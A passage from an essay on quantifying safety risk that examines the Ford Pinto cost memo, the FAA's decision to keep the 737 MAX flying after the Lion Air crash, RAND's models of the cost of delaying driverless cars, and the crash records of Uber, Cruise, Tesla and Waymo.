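The memo's argument against the rule is still open to criticism because its conclusion depends on the value it gives to a life. If the other figures stay the same, the benefits equal the costs when a life is valued at about $690,000. American regulators now use more than $13 million, or roughly $1.9 million in 1973 prices. At that value, the benefit of saving the 180 lives alone would be more than twice the cost. People were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but lost production was probably still a poor measure of what their lives were worth to them.

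Ford's cost estimate was probably also too high. NHTSA adopted the rollover test along with tests for side and rear impacts, and later estimated that the whole standard cost $8.50 to $9.70 per car, less than Ford had estimated for the rollover part alone. The number of deaths prevented is much harder to judge. In 1983 the agency credited the standard with preventing 400 deaths a year, but in 1990, with more data, it found fewer fires and no effect on deaths.

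The case against the Pinto's design rests on other evidence. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about Ford's criminal trial in Indiana, lists the accusations that circulated before it, including that Ford had rushed the car to market and that its own tests had exposed the design's weakness. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. A year later, a California appeals court upheld damages for a boy severely burned in a Pinto. It accepted evidence that prototypes had leaked fuel in Ford's tests at 21 miles per hour, and that changes costing about $15 a car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

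Ford wasn't the only carmaker whose fuel tanks could rupture in a rear-end collision. In car-to-car crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1973, at just under 40 miles per hour, a Pinto's tank tore open against its own axle housing and leaked more than a quart of fuel a minute, and a bracket on a Chevrolet Vega pierced the Vega's tank. It seems likely that Ford knew the Pinto's tank was vulnerable and sold the car without an affordable repair, but the famous memo isn't the evidence for this.

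### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the software. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

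The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to stop unwanted tail movements, and finished a risk analysis on 3 December, as FlightGlobal reported. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the method. Analysts multiply the number of times they expect the fault to occur during the fleet's remaining life by the chance that an occurrence will end in an accident, and then by the share of people exposed who will die.

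The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an inquiry by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the assumptions behind the FAA's estimate of deaths. The FAA assumed that Boeing would build 4,800 aircraft, that the fleet would fly for 30 years, that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when the software misfired, and that there would be five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board. It estimated a little over 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths if the emergency directive stayed in force but nobody repaired the software. Fifteen crashes at one per 100 misfires implies that the FAA expected about 1,500 misfires.

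If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, 15 crashes would come to about one in 29 million flight hours, roughly 35 times the one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA's form for the review board that considered the analysis, reprinted in a hearing record by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), also attributed the danger to a single false sensor reading, a kind of danger that the rule about single failures is meant to exclude. Boeing's answer, given to American Airlines pilots that November, was that a trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup.

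The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It expected a repair by July 2019 and never meant the fleet to fly for 30 years with the fault. Boeing's target for the repair was 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

By the FAA's figures, the risk during the repair looked modest. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash a year for every 9,600 aircraft. With 300 to 500 aircraft in service for the seven months until July, the chance of another crash was about 2 or 3 per cent, which means roughly five expected deaths. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same risk for every aircraft in every year. But it is the strongest argument for the FAA's decision, and it makes the decision easier to understand than the total of 15 crashes does.

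The forecast depended on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope. If one crew in 10 failed instead, the forecast would rise to 150 crashes, with about a 20 per cent chance of one before July. The FAA had reason to doubt its assumption, because one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had lost control. The other crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and recovered with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. Two cases are very few, but if 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of at least one crash in two cases would be only 2 per cent.

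Boeing also had evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software and called the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots are expected to recognise and react to this kind of fault in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had assumed that the 99 crews would react within 10 seconds. In Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), a member of Congress described the alarms they would have faced while doing so as "a cacophony".

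On 10 March 2019, about a month before Boeing's target date, the software pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after another false sensor reading. The crash killed all 157 people on board. Some FAA engineers wanted to ground the MAX immediately, but senior officials overruled them, according to a later investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general (AP, *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying*, 2023). One engineer's draft analysis put the risk at 13 times the relevant FAA standard, according to Airlinerwatch (2023), but it stayed unfinished because detailed flight data were missing. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after most other countries had done so.

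### The regulator's defence

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, defended the decision before the House committee in December 2019. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient. He also said that in late 2018 it did not really know the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In later written answers, he accepted that the agency had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered the software. He also wrote that by the time the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that the design had to change.

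Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that airliners rely on pilots to do certain things, and that the software's dependence on one sensor had not seriously concerned him. Relying on pilots was a weak defence of the MAX, because nobody had tested whether ordinary crews could manage this failure, though the principle is reasonable in general, since pilots do deal with many failures.

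Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, told the Senate that people could argue about what Boeing and the FAA should have known before the first crash, but that there was "no excuse" after it (Stumo 2020, *Statement of Michael Stumo*). The record supports that distinction, because the FAA knew which software had to change and still let the flights continue. The Comet's operators, by contrast, resumed flights in 1954 without knowing why the first aircraft had broken up.

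The second crash showed that a crew could lose control even with the directive in force, and a defender of the precedent argument could cite this as a lesson of the crash. But Boeing and the FAA could have learned it by putting airline crews in a simulator. The investigations after the second crash also led to more repairs than Boeing had planned. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told pilots that the repair might take about six weeks. The final order of November 2020 required new software, new crew procedures, rerouted wiring and a test of the sensors (Federal Register, 2020).

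### Who knew, and who could check

Regulators' reasoning for the limit of one failure in a billion hours is public, so anyone can object to the assumption of 100 failures. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a particular aircraft meets the limit, because the manufacturer does most of the analysis. For the MAX, the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS but then handed final approval back to Boeing. Insurance Journal reports that the FAA's certification engineers examined the software in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

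Ford sent its figures to a regulator that had reasons to challenge them, and the table is simple enough that any reader can redo it with a different value for a life. Pinto buyers, however, had no comparable information about rear-end collisions. They could have chosen another car if they had known about Ford's tests.

People who boarded a MAX in early 2019 knew the least. Pilots had heard about MCAS by then, but not about the forecast of 15 crashes. PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019) and other outlets did not report it until December 2019, nine months after the second crash. Even Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with the forecast's details, and the committee could not find out which other senior officials had seen it. Passengers seldom choose a flight by aircraft model anyway, and the FAA's forecast also included people on the ground, who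 could not choose whether to take the risk.

The National Academies explain that Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's method in 2020. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The reviewers could still examine the general method, and the National Academies found that it did not fully account for uncertainty in its results. This flaw matters a great deal when a single guess about pilots can change the forecast tenfold.

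The calculations also involved different alternatives. An airliner's designers can add a second sensor or change the software before the plane carries passengers. Ford's table compared one $11 change with doing nothing, and left out any cheaper change that might have saved some of the 180 lives. The FAA could have the MAX repaired while it kept flying or ground it until it was repaired. Grounding it would have cost Boeing and the airlines a great deal of money but probably caused few deaths, because most passengers could have flown in other airliners. The delay argument therefore gave little support to keeping the MAX in the air.

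The FAA's method had no numerical threshold for grounding an aircraft, and the National Academies thought it should not, because the agency's head needs room for judgement. Without a threshold, it is more important to record the reasons for a decision. HSToday reported that the inspector general later asked the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet and to revise its risk handbook. The FAA agreed to both.

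## Models of the cost of waiting for driverless cars

The argument against delay is much stronger for driverless cars than it was for the 737 MAX. Keeping driverless cars off the road leaves people driving themselves, and tens of thousands of Americans die in crashes every year. The best-known estimates of the harm from waiting come from RAND, an American policy research institute.

### Proving safety by driving

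In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel in tests to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They started from the 2013 American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the chance of a death in any one mile, F, about 0.0000000109.

Suppose a driverless car is exactly that dangerous. It has a chance of 1 − F of getting through one mile without a death, and a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of getting through n miles. For 95 per cent confidence, testers must drive so far that a car this dangerous would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

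(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Over that distance, human drivers would kill three people on average, and nobody about one time in 20. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Even a car safer than human drivers could easily fail the test. A car 50 per cent safer would have a 22 per cent chance of finishing without a death, and one 90 per cent safer would have a 74 per cent chance.

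Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer, because chance can hide a small difference. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people, and cars 20 per cent safer would kill about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance required. Showing that a car is only 5 per cent safer takes 215 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

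| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting reported injuries | Miles, counting reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

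Measuring the death rate of driverless cars to within 20 per cent would mean waiting for about 96 deaths, but a large improvement over human drivers is easier to prove. Human drivers would kill about six people in 580 million miles, so two deaths or fewer over that distance would be good evidence that driverless cars were safer. If they were 80 per cent safer, the chance of seeing so few deaths would be nearly nine in ten.

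These distances are probably too short, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human fatality rate as fixed and exactly known. The rate had been 1.73 in 1994 and could keep falling during a long test. They also included motorcyclists in that rate, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users in general. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

Engineers, however, always know more about a car than how far it has driven. In December 2025, a researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system-safety mailing list described later work that adds road miles to whatever evidence engineers already had. The researcher thought this more realistic, but found that strong claims were still hard to prove and that the answer depended heavily on how confident one was at the start.

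In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra drew the awkward conclusion that the best test of whether driverless cars are safe enough to release widely is to release a lot of them. With 10,000 cars instead of 100, the 275 million miles would take only about six weeks. Even if the cars turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about six people instead of three, and a regulator could then stop the trial. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as results come in.

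### The 2017 model

A year later Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves tried to estimate how many lives waiting would cost. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model that compares deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. The user has to supply all the important inputs:

- how fast travel would grow without driverless cars, and how much more people would travel with them
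- how much safer ordinary cars will become
- when driverless cars arrive, how quickly people take them up, and what share of miles they finally cover
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can be upgraded

Kalra and Groves say the model does not predict any of these things. They used it to compare releasing the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

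Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long term, and in most of them over the short term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the benefit at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. According to the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, waiting came close to matching early release only if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

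RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives the pair of scenarios that people usually quote:

| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at release, against human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years from release to 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair, the cars go on sale twenty years earlier, but wide use brings the nearly perfect car forward by only about five years. Learning on the road therefore can't explain much of the difference of 520,000 lives.

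### What drives the result

A much simpler calculation gives almost the same ratio between the two totals and shows more clearly why they differ. Suppose 40,000 people would die each year if people did all the driving. Suppose also that driverless cars' share of miles rises linearly to 80 per cent, and that their safety improves linearly too. The lives saved in a year are then 40,000 × the driverless share × the improvement over human drivers. In a year when driverless cars cover 20 per cent of miles and are 90 per cent safer, they save 40,000 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 7,200 lives.

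With RAND's dates, releasing driverless cars in 2020 saves 840,000 lives by 2070, and releasing them in 2040 saves 432,000. Both totals are about a quarter lower than RAND's, mainly because this version leaves out the growth in travel. Each of the other rows changes some of the assumptions.

| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 10% safer, then 90% safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
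| Release in 2040, 90% safer | 432,000 |
| Release in 2020, already 90% safer | 864,000 |
| Release in 2020, 10% safer, but not 90% safer until 2040 | 821,000 |
| Release in 2020, 10% safer, but 60 years to reach 80% of miles | 584,000 |
| Release in 2020, twice as deadly as human drivers, then 90% safer by 2035 | 807,000 |
| Release in 2020, twice as deadly, and not 90% safer until 2070 | 236,000 |
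| Release in 2020, 10% safer, banned from 2025 to 2045, then a fresh start | 228,000 |
| Release in 2023, 90% safer after work in simulation, 30 years to reach 80% of miles | 922,000 |

The car's safety on the day of release has little effect on the number of deaths. Starting at 10 per cent safer instead of 90 per cent leads to only 24,000 more deaths over fifty years, because few people own the cars before they improve. If engineers learned nothing from road use, and the cars took until 2040 to become 90 per cent safer whether or not they were released early, early release would lead to only another 19,000 deaths.

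The speed of adoption and the length of the delay matter far more. The cars save about 50 people in the first year after release, but each year of delay leads to about 29,000 more deaths over the following decades, because the calculation moves the whole rise in adoption back by a year. Most of these deaths therefore depend on the assumption that a late start delays all later adoption equally. This may be true if people need decades to replace their cars and to trust the new ones, but it is less likely if buyers adopt a proven car much faster than an unproven one.

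### When waiting wins

RAND's own scenarios allow for some of that. In them, driverless cars take 30 years to reach 80 per cent of miles driven after a late release and 40 years after an early one. On those figures, waiting for a car that is 90 per cent safer saves more lives than releasing early if the wait is shorter than about six years. During that wait, engineers would need to learn nearly everything in simulation, on test tracks and with small supervised fleets.

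The Brad Ideas blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues the opposite, that safety will improve mostly through miles on real roads. Its mechanism is plausible. When one car makes a mistake, its makers learn of it immediately and can often deploy a fix within days or weeks, and other developers can learn from it too. But developers can learn much the same from a mistake made by a car with a trained driver ready to take over.

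Later evidence supports both sides. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles in Waymo cars, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than with human drivers. Americans drive more than 50,000 times that distance in a year, so Waymo made its cars much safer than human drivers without wide use. But this took far longer than six years, as the Google project that became Waymo had been testing cars since 2009.

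Releasing a car that is worse than human drivers can still be better than waiting. Kalra suggested in 2016 that it might save lives overall if it made the cars improve faster. In the simple version, a car that starts out twice as deadly as people causes about 8,300 extra deaths in its first eight years but still saves far more lives overall than one released in 2040. If it improves much more slowly, becoming 90 per cent safer only in 2070, it causes about 92,000 extra deaths over 26 years, and waiting saves far more lives. Nobody can be sure in advance how fast a car will improve, and the extra deaths would come before any lives were saved.

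A public backlash could do more damage than a poor car. If early release led to a ban from 2025 to 2045, and adoption then started again from nothing and took 40 years, early release would save only about half as many lives as waiting until 2040. But if early release would save 840,000 lives without a ban, and late release carries no risk of one, waiting is better only when the chance of the twenty-year ban is above two-thirds.

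Jack Barkenbus of Vanderbilt University argued in 2018 that nuclear power and genetically modified crops had already suffered this kind of backlash. He recommended starting with technology that assists human drivers, which would delay the full benefit but save some lives immediately.

### The authors' caveats

Kalra and Groves took the risk of backlash seriously, though it isn't among the model's listed inputs. Kalra said that an outcry over a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt" and might lead to the greatest loss of life. She thought the cars should probably be released when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her view is much more cautious than the finding that early release was better in every scenario.

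They also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become 10 per cent safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 50 billion miles of driving to show a 10 per cent improvement in the death rate. A regulator who adopted the 10 per cent policy could not use deaths in tests to check that a car qualified, and would have to rely on injuries, lesser crashes or simulation. Researchers are still working on the problem, and Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a way to assess how a car behaves in traffic before its makers deploy it in large numbers.

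Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). RAND itself calls the forces involved "deeply uncertain" on the page for its online version of the model, *Enemy of Good* (2017).

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report, which RAND paid for from donations and its own income. The tie is a reason to examine the choice of scenarios closely, but anyone can rerun the model with different inputs. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock was inconvenient for the industry, because it showed that companies could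 not prove their cars safe from the miles they had driven alone.

### Other ways to prevent the same deaths

Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object to promoters presenting driverless cars as the only answer to road deaths. Cars were becoming safer long before models with artificial intelligence went on sale. Bailey and Erickson point to the Safe System approach, which accepts that people will make mistakes and holds road designers responsible for making those mistakes survivable. A roundabout, for example, slows traffic and makes collisions glancing rather than side-on. Maryland reported in 2004 that fatal crashes had fallen by 100 per cent at intersections where it built roundabouts.

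Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Few people die at any one intersection, so a fall to zero may be partly luck. A study of 53 countries found the lowest death rates, and the fastest falls, in those that had adopted a Safe System approach. But Sweden and the Netherlands, which were among the pioneers, differ from countries with dangerous roads in many other ways. Bailey and Erickson suggested that the rise in American deaths up to 2016 might be ordinary variation, but by 2021 deaths had risen to 43,230.

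Their main point still holds, and it applies to the RAND comparison. Kalra and Groves let users assume that ordinary cars will become safer, but they compared release dates for driverless cars and did not compare driverless cars with other uses of the same money and effort. Suppose better roads, speed limits and ordinary cars immediately halved the death rate for human driving in the simple calculation above. A driverless car 10 per cent safer than today's drivers would then be considerably more dangerous than the people it replaced, at least at first. The advantage of releasing driverless cars in 2020 instead of 2040 would fall from 408,000 lives to 168,000.

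Halving the rate at once is unrealistic, but driver assistance alone could achieve a good part of that reduction over time. *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, used records of crashes from 2017 to 2019 to project similar crashes up to 2050. For each crash, the researchers estimated the chance that a car would have automatic braking, lane keeping or a similar system, that the driver would have it on, and that it would work. They projected that these systems would prevent about 249,000 deaths from 2021 to 2050, or 22 per cent of the total. With slower uptake the figure was a little over 150,000, and with faster uptake nearly 300,000.

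Equipment that carmakers already sell could therefore save some of the lives that RAND credited to early driverless cars. But even in the optimistic case, almost 850,000 people would still die over those thirty years, so driver assistance doesn't remove the case for driverless cars. A country can also build roundabouts while allowing driverless cars. Bailey and Erickson's objection is strongest when politicians treat the promise of driverless cars as a reason to neglect measures that work now.

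### Tesla's 900,000 lives

Companies have made much larger claims than RAND. After a driver died in one of its cars in California, Tesla said that about 1.25 million people die on the world's roads each year, and that applying "the current safety level of a Tesla vehicle" would save about 900,000 of them. Bailey and Erickson quote this claim and a prediction by John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, that driverless cars would prevent all 1.25 million deaths.

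Tesla's figure means a death rate 72 per cent below the world average. Teslas could well have had such a rate without help from their software, because they were new and expensive and their buyers mostly drove them on good roads in rich countries. The world's road deaths include motorcyclists, pedestrians and people in old cars without airbags. Careful drivers also tend to choose safer cars, as Winston and colleagues found for airbags and antilock brakes. A fair comparison would be with other new cars of similar price, driven by similar people on the same roads.

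The claim also depends on the cars working everywhere. Bailey and Erickson describe Indian roads with few markings and constant repairs, and quote the chairman of India's largest carmaker as saying that no technology would work where nobody obeys the rules. Even if the rate did carry over, the yearly saving would reach 900,000 only once Teslas, or equally safe cars, had replaced every vehicle in the world. RAND allowed 40 years for driverless cars to reach 80 per cent of miles in one rich country. The figure also referred to cars that people were driving, so it was not an estimate of how many lives driverless cars would save, let alone how many would be lost by delaying them.

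### Newer models and slow adoption

Researchers have since been able to replace guesses about safety with measurements, at least for injuries. A University of Toronto team forecast American road injuries up to 2035 for the journal *JAMA Surgery*, using federal data from 2009 to 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Toronto researchers explore whether fully automated vehicles could reduce traffic injuries*. The team assumed that driverless cars reduce injuries by 80 per cent, based on Waymo's results, and also tested a more cautious 50 per cent.

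Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* reports results ranging from about 67,000 injuries prevented, if driverless cars cover 1 per cent of miles and are 50 per cent safer, to more than a million, if they reach 10 per cent of miles by 2035 and are 80 per cent safer. Most of the difference comes from adoption, which varies tenfold, while the assumed safety benefit less than doubles. The lower figure equals about eleven days of American road injuries at the 2013 rate, and the higher one about five months.

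*Optimal Automated Vehicle Piloting* (Dhaness, 2025) studies when to start a pilot programme rather than when to allow general sale. Its three models compare early risks with later gains, accounting for learning and for how the technology spreads. When to start a pilot is probably closer to the choice officials face, since a pilot can supply evidence without committing the whole country.

None of these later models repeats the RAND comparison with new data and gets the opposite result. They do suggest that the speed of adoption deserves more attention than the safety threshold, and forecasts of adoption vary widely. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) cites one forecast in which automated vehicles make up 1 per cent of the total in 2040 and another in which every new vehicle is automated by 2050.

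Adoption has been very slow so far. IIHS gives company figures for Waymo's three main cities that add up to about 39 million driverless miles in 2024, or roughly one in every 84,000 miles driven in America that year. The simple version of RAND's early-release scenario, which assumes that adoption grows in a straight line, would have put the share at 8 per cent by then. That assumption exaggerates adoption in the early years, but not by enough to explain why the scenario's share is thousands of times the actual one.

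It would be wrong to blame regulators' caution for the lives that driverless cars have not saved. Federal guidelines on the cars were voluntary in 2017. By 2019, as Bailey and Erickson noted, Tesla, Uber and Daimler had dropped some of their programmes or postponed their dates, and in 2023 nobody in America could yet buy a fully driverless car. A model like RAND's can show that a long wait leads to many more deaths if a safer car is ready and would spread steadily once on sale, but it can't show that such a car exists or that a rule is keeping it off the road.

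## The road record of driverless cars

The road record helps show how safe driverless cars have become and who was hurt while companies were developing them. Four American companies have put automated cars on public roads in quite different ways.

| Company | How it put cars on the road | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Test cars with an employee at the wheel | A test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Tests stopped for nine months; Uber sold the unit in 2020 |
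| Cruise | Driverless taxis, in several cities by 2023 | A taxi dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023 | California suspended its permits; the service closed in 2024 |
| Tesla | Driver assistance, sold to the public from 2015 | Inattentive drivers died in repeated crashes | Tesla recalled the software in two million cars in 2023 |
| Waymo | Driverless taxis, opened city by city from 2020 | Cars passed school buses and entered roadworks | Waymo recalled software and paused freeway rides in 2026 |

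### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes the last few seconds before the crash.

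The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was roughly 370 feet away, and a car at that speed needs only about 100 feet of hard braking to stop on a dry road. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a cyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that with each new label the software treated her as a new object and lost track of where she had been heading. It also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's engineers had in effect assumed that everyone would follow the rule motor clubs taught Americans in the 1920s, that people who cross elsewhere do not belong in the street.

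The software determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and to rely on the employee instead. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

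Uber had removed safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the system's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the employees, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as the reason for several contributing failures. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

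After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber could have learned all of this without a death. Volvo sold the car with the braking system, other companies already used two-person crews, and engineers could have tested the car by walking a bicycle across a test track. But the crash is also a problem for the recommendation to start with supervised trials, because it happened during one. An employee at the wheel makes a test safer only if somebody makes sure that the employee is watching the road.

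### Cruise's withdrawal

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, opened its driverless taxis to the public in San Francisco in 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and drove away. The taxi braked but also hit her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to clear the lane with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, according to Liu and colleagues. She survived with serious injuries.

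California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging. The suspension covered both the permit to deploy cars and the permit to test them without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. It recalled the software in 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

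This fault supports the precedent argument better than Uber's did. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, and an engineer might not have thought of the exception. The situation may not be especially rare, though. In August 2026 another vehicle struck a pedestrian in Dallas and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). The Waymo slowed before it hit the pedestrian, who died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

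Kalra had feared that an outcry over one crash could halt the whole industry. The outcry over this crash halted one company, which had misled its regulators, while Waymo kept expanding in the same city.

### Tesla's drivers

In October 2015 Tesla activated Autopilot in cars it had already sold. The system steers, brakes and accelerates but needs the driver's constant attention. In May 2016 a driver using it died in Florida when his car went under the trailer of a truck crossing the highway. Federal investigators concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to yield, but also that Tesla's design had let the car's driver stop paying attention for long periods on a road unsuitable for the system. They recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and find a better way to check that drivers are watching.

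Tesla did not adopt the restriction. In March 2019 another driver died in Florida in almost the same way, under another crossing trailer. Between those two crashes, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in California while its driver had a game running on his phone. Tesla made its claim about saving 900,000 lives after the California crash.

NHTSA, the road safety regulator, closed its first investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened a second in 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled the software in about two million cars to add stronger warnings. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

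These deaths show that a company can have a fatal crash, receive an official explanation and a specific recommendation, and then have nearly the same crash again. The underlying problem was also familiar. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and makes it hard to stay attentive, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. The deaths don't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because Tesla owners had driven billions of miles with it and nobody has a good estimate of how many people would have died driving those miles without it.

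### Waymo's figures

Waymo added cities slowly, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table compares how many crashes they had with how many Waymo would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
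| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Some of the counts were calculated from Waymo's published rates. The limits are approximate and were calculated as if the figures for human drivers were exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. The real uncertainty is larger, and most of it comes from the comparison with human drivers.

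IIHS, which insurers fund, independently checked an earlier part of this record. It reviewed reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, they had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

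### Which human drivers?

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in each area, excluding freeways. The result also depends on several other choices.

Police never hear about many crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent.

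Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of a city where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. After this adjustment, the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. This matters greatly for any one city but less for the overall finding, because Waymo's rate for all cities, 0.67, would still be 66 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five areas.

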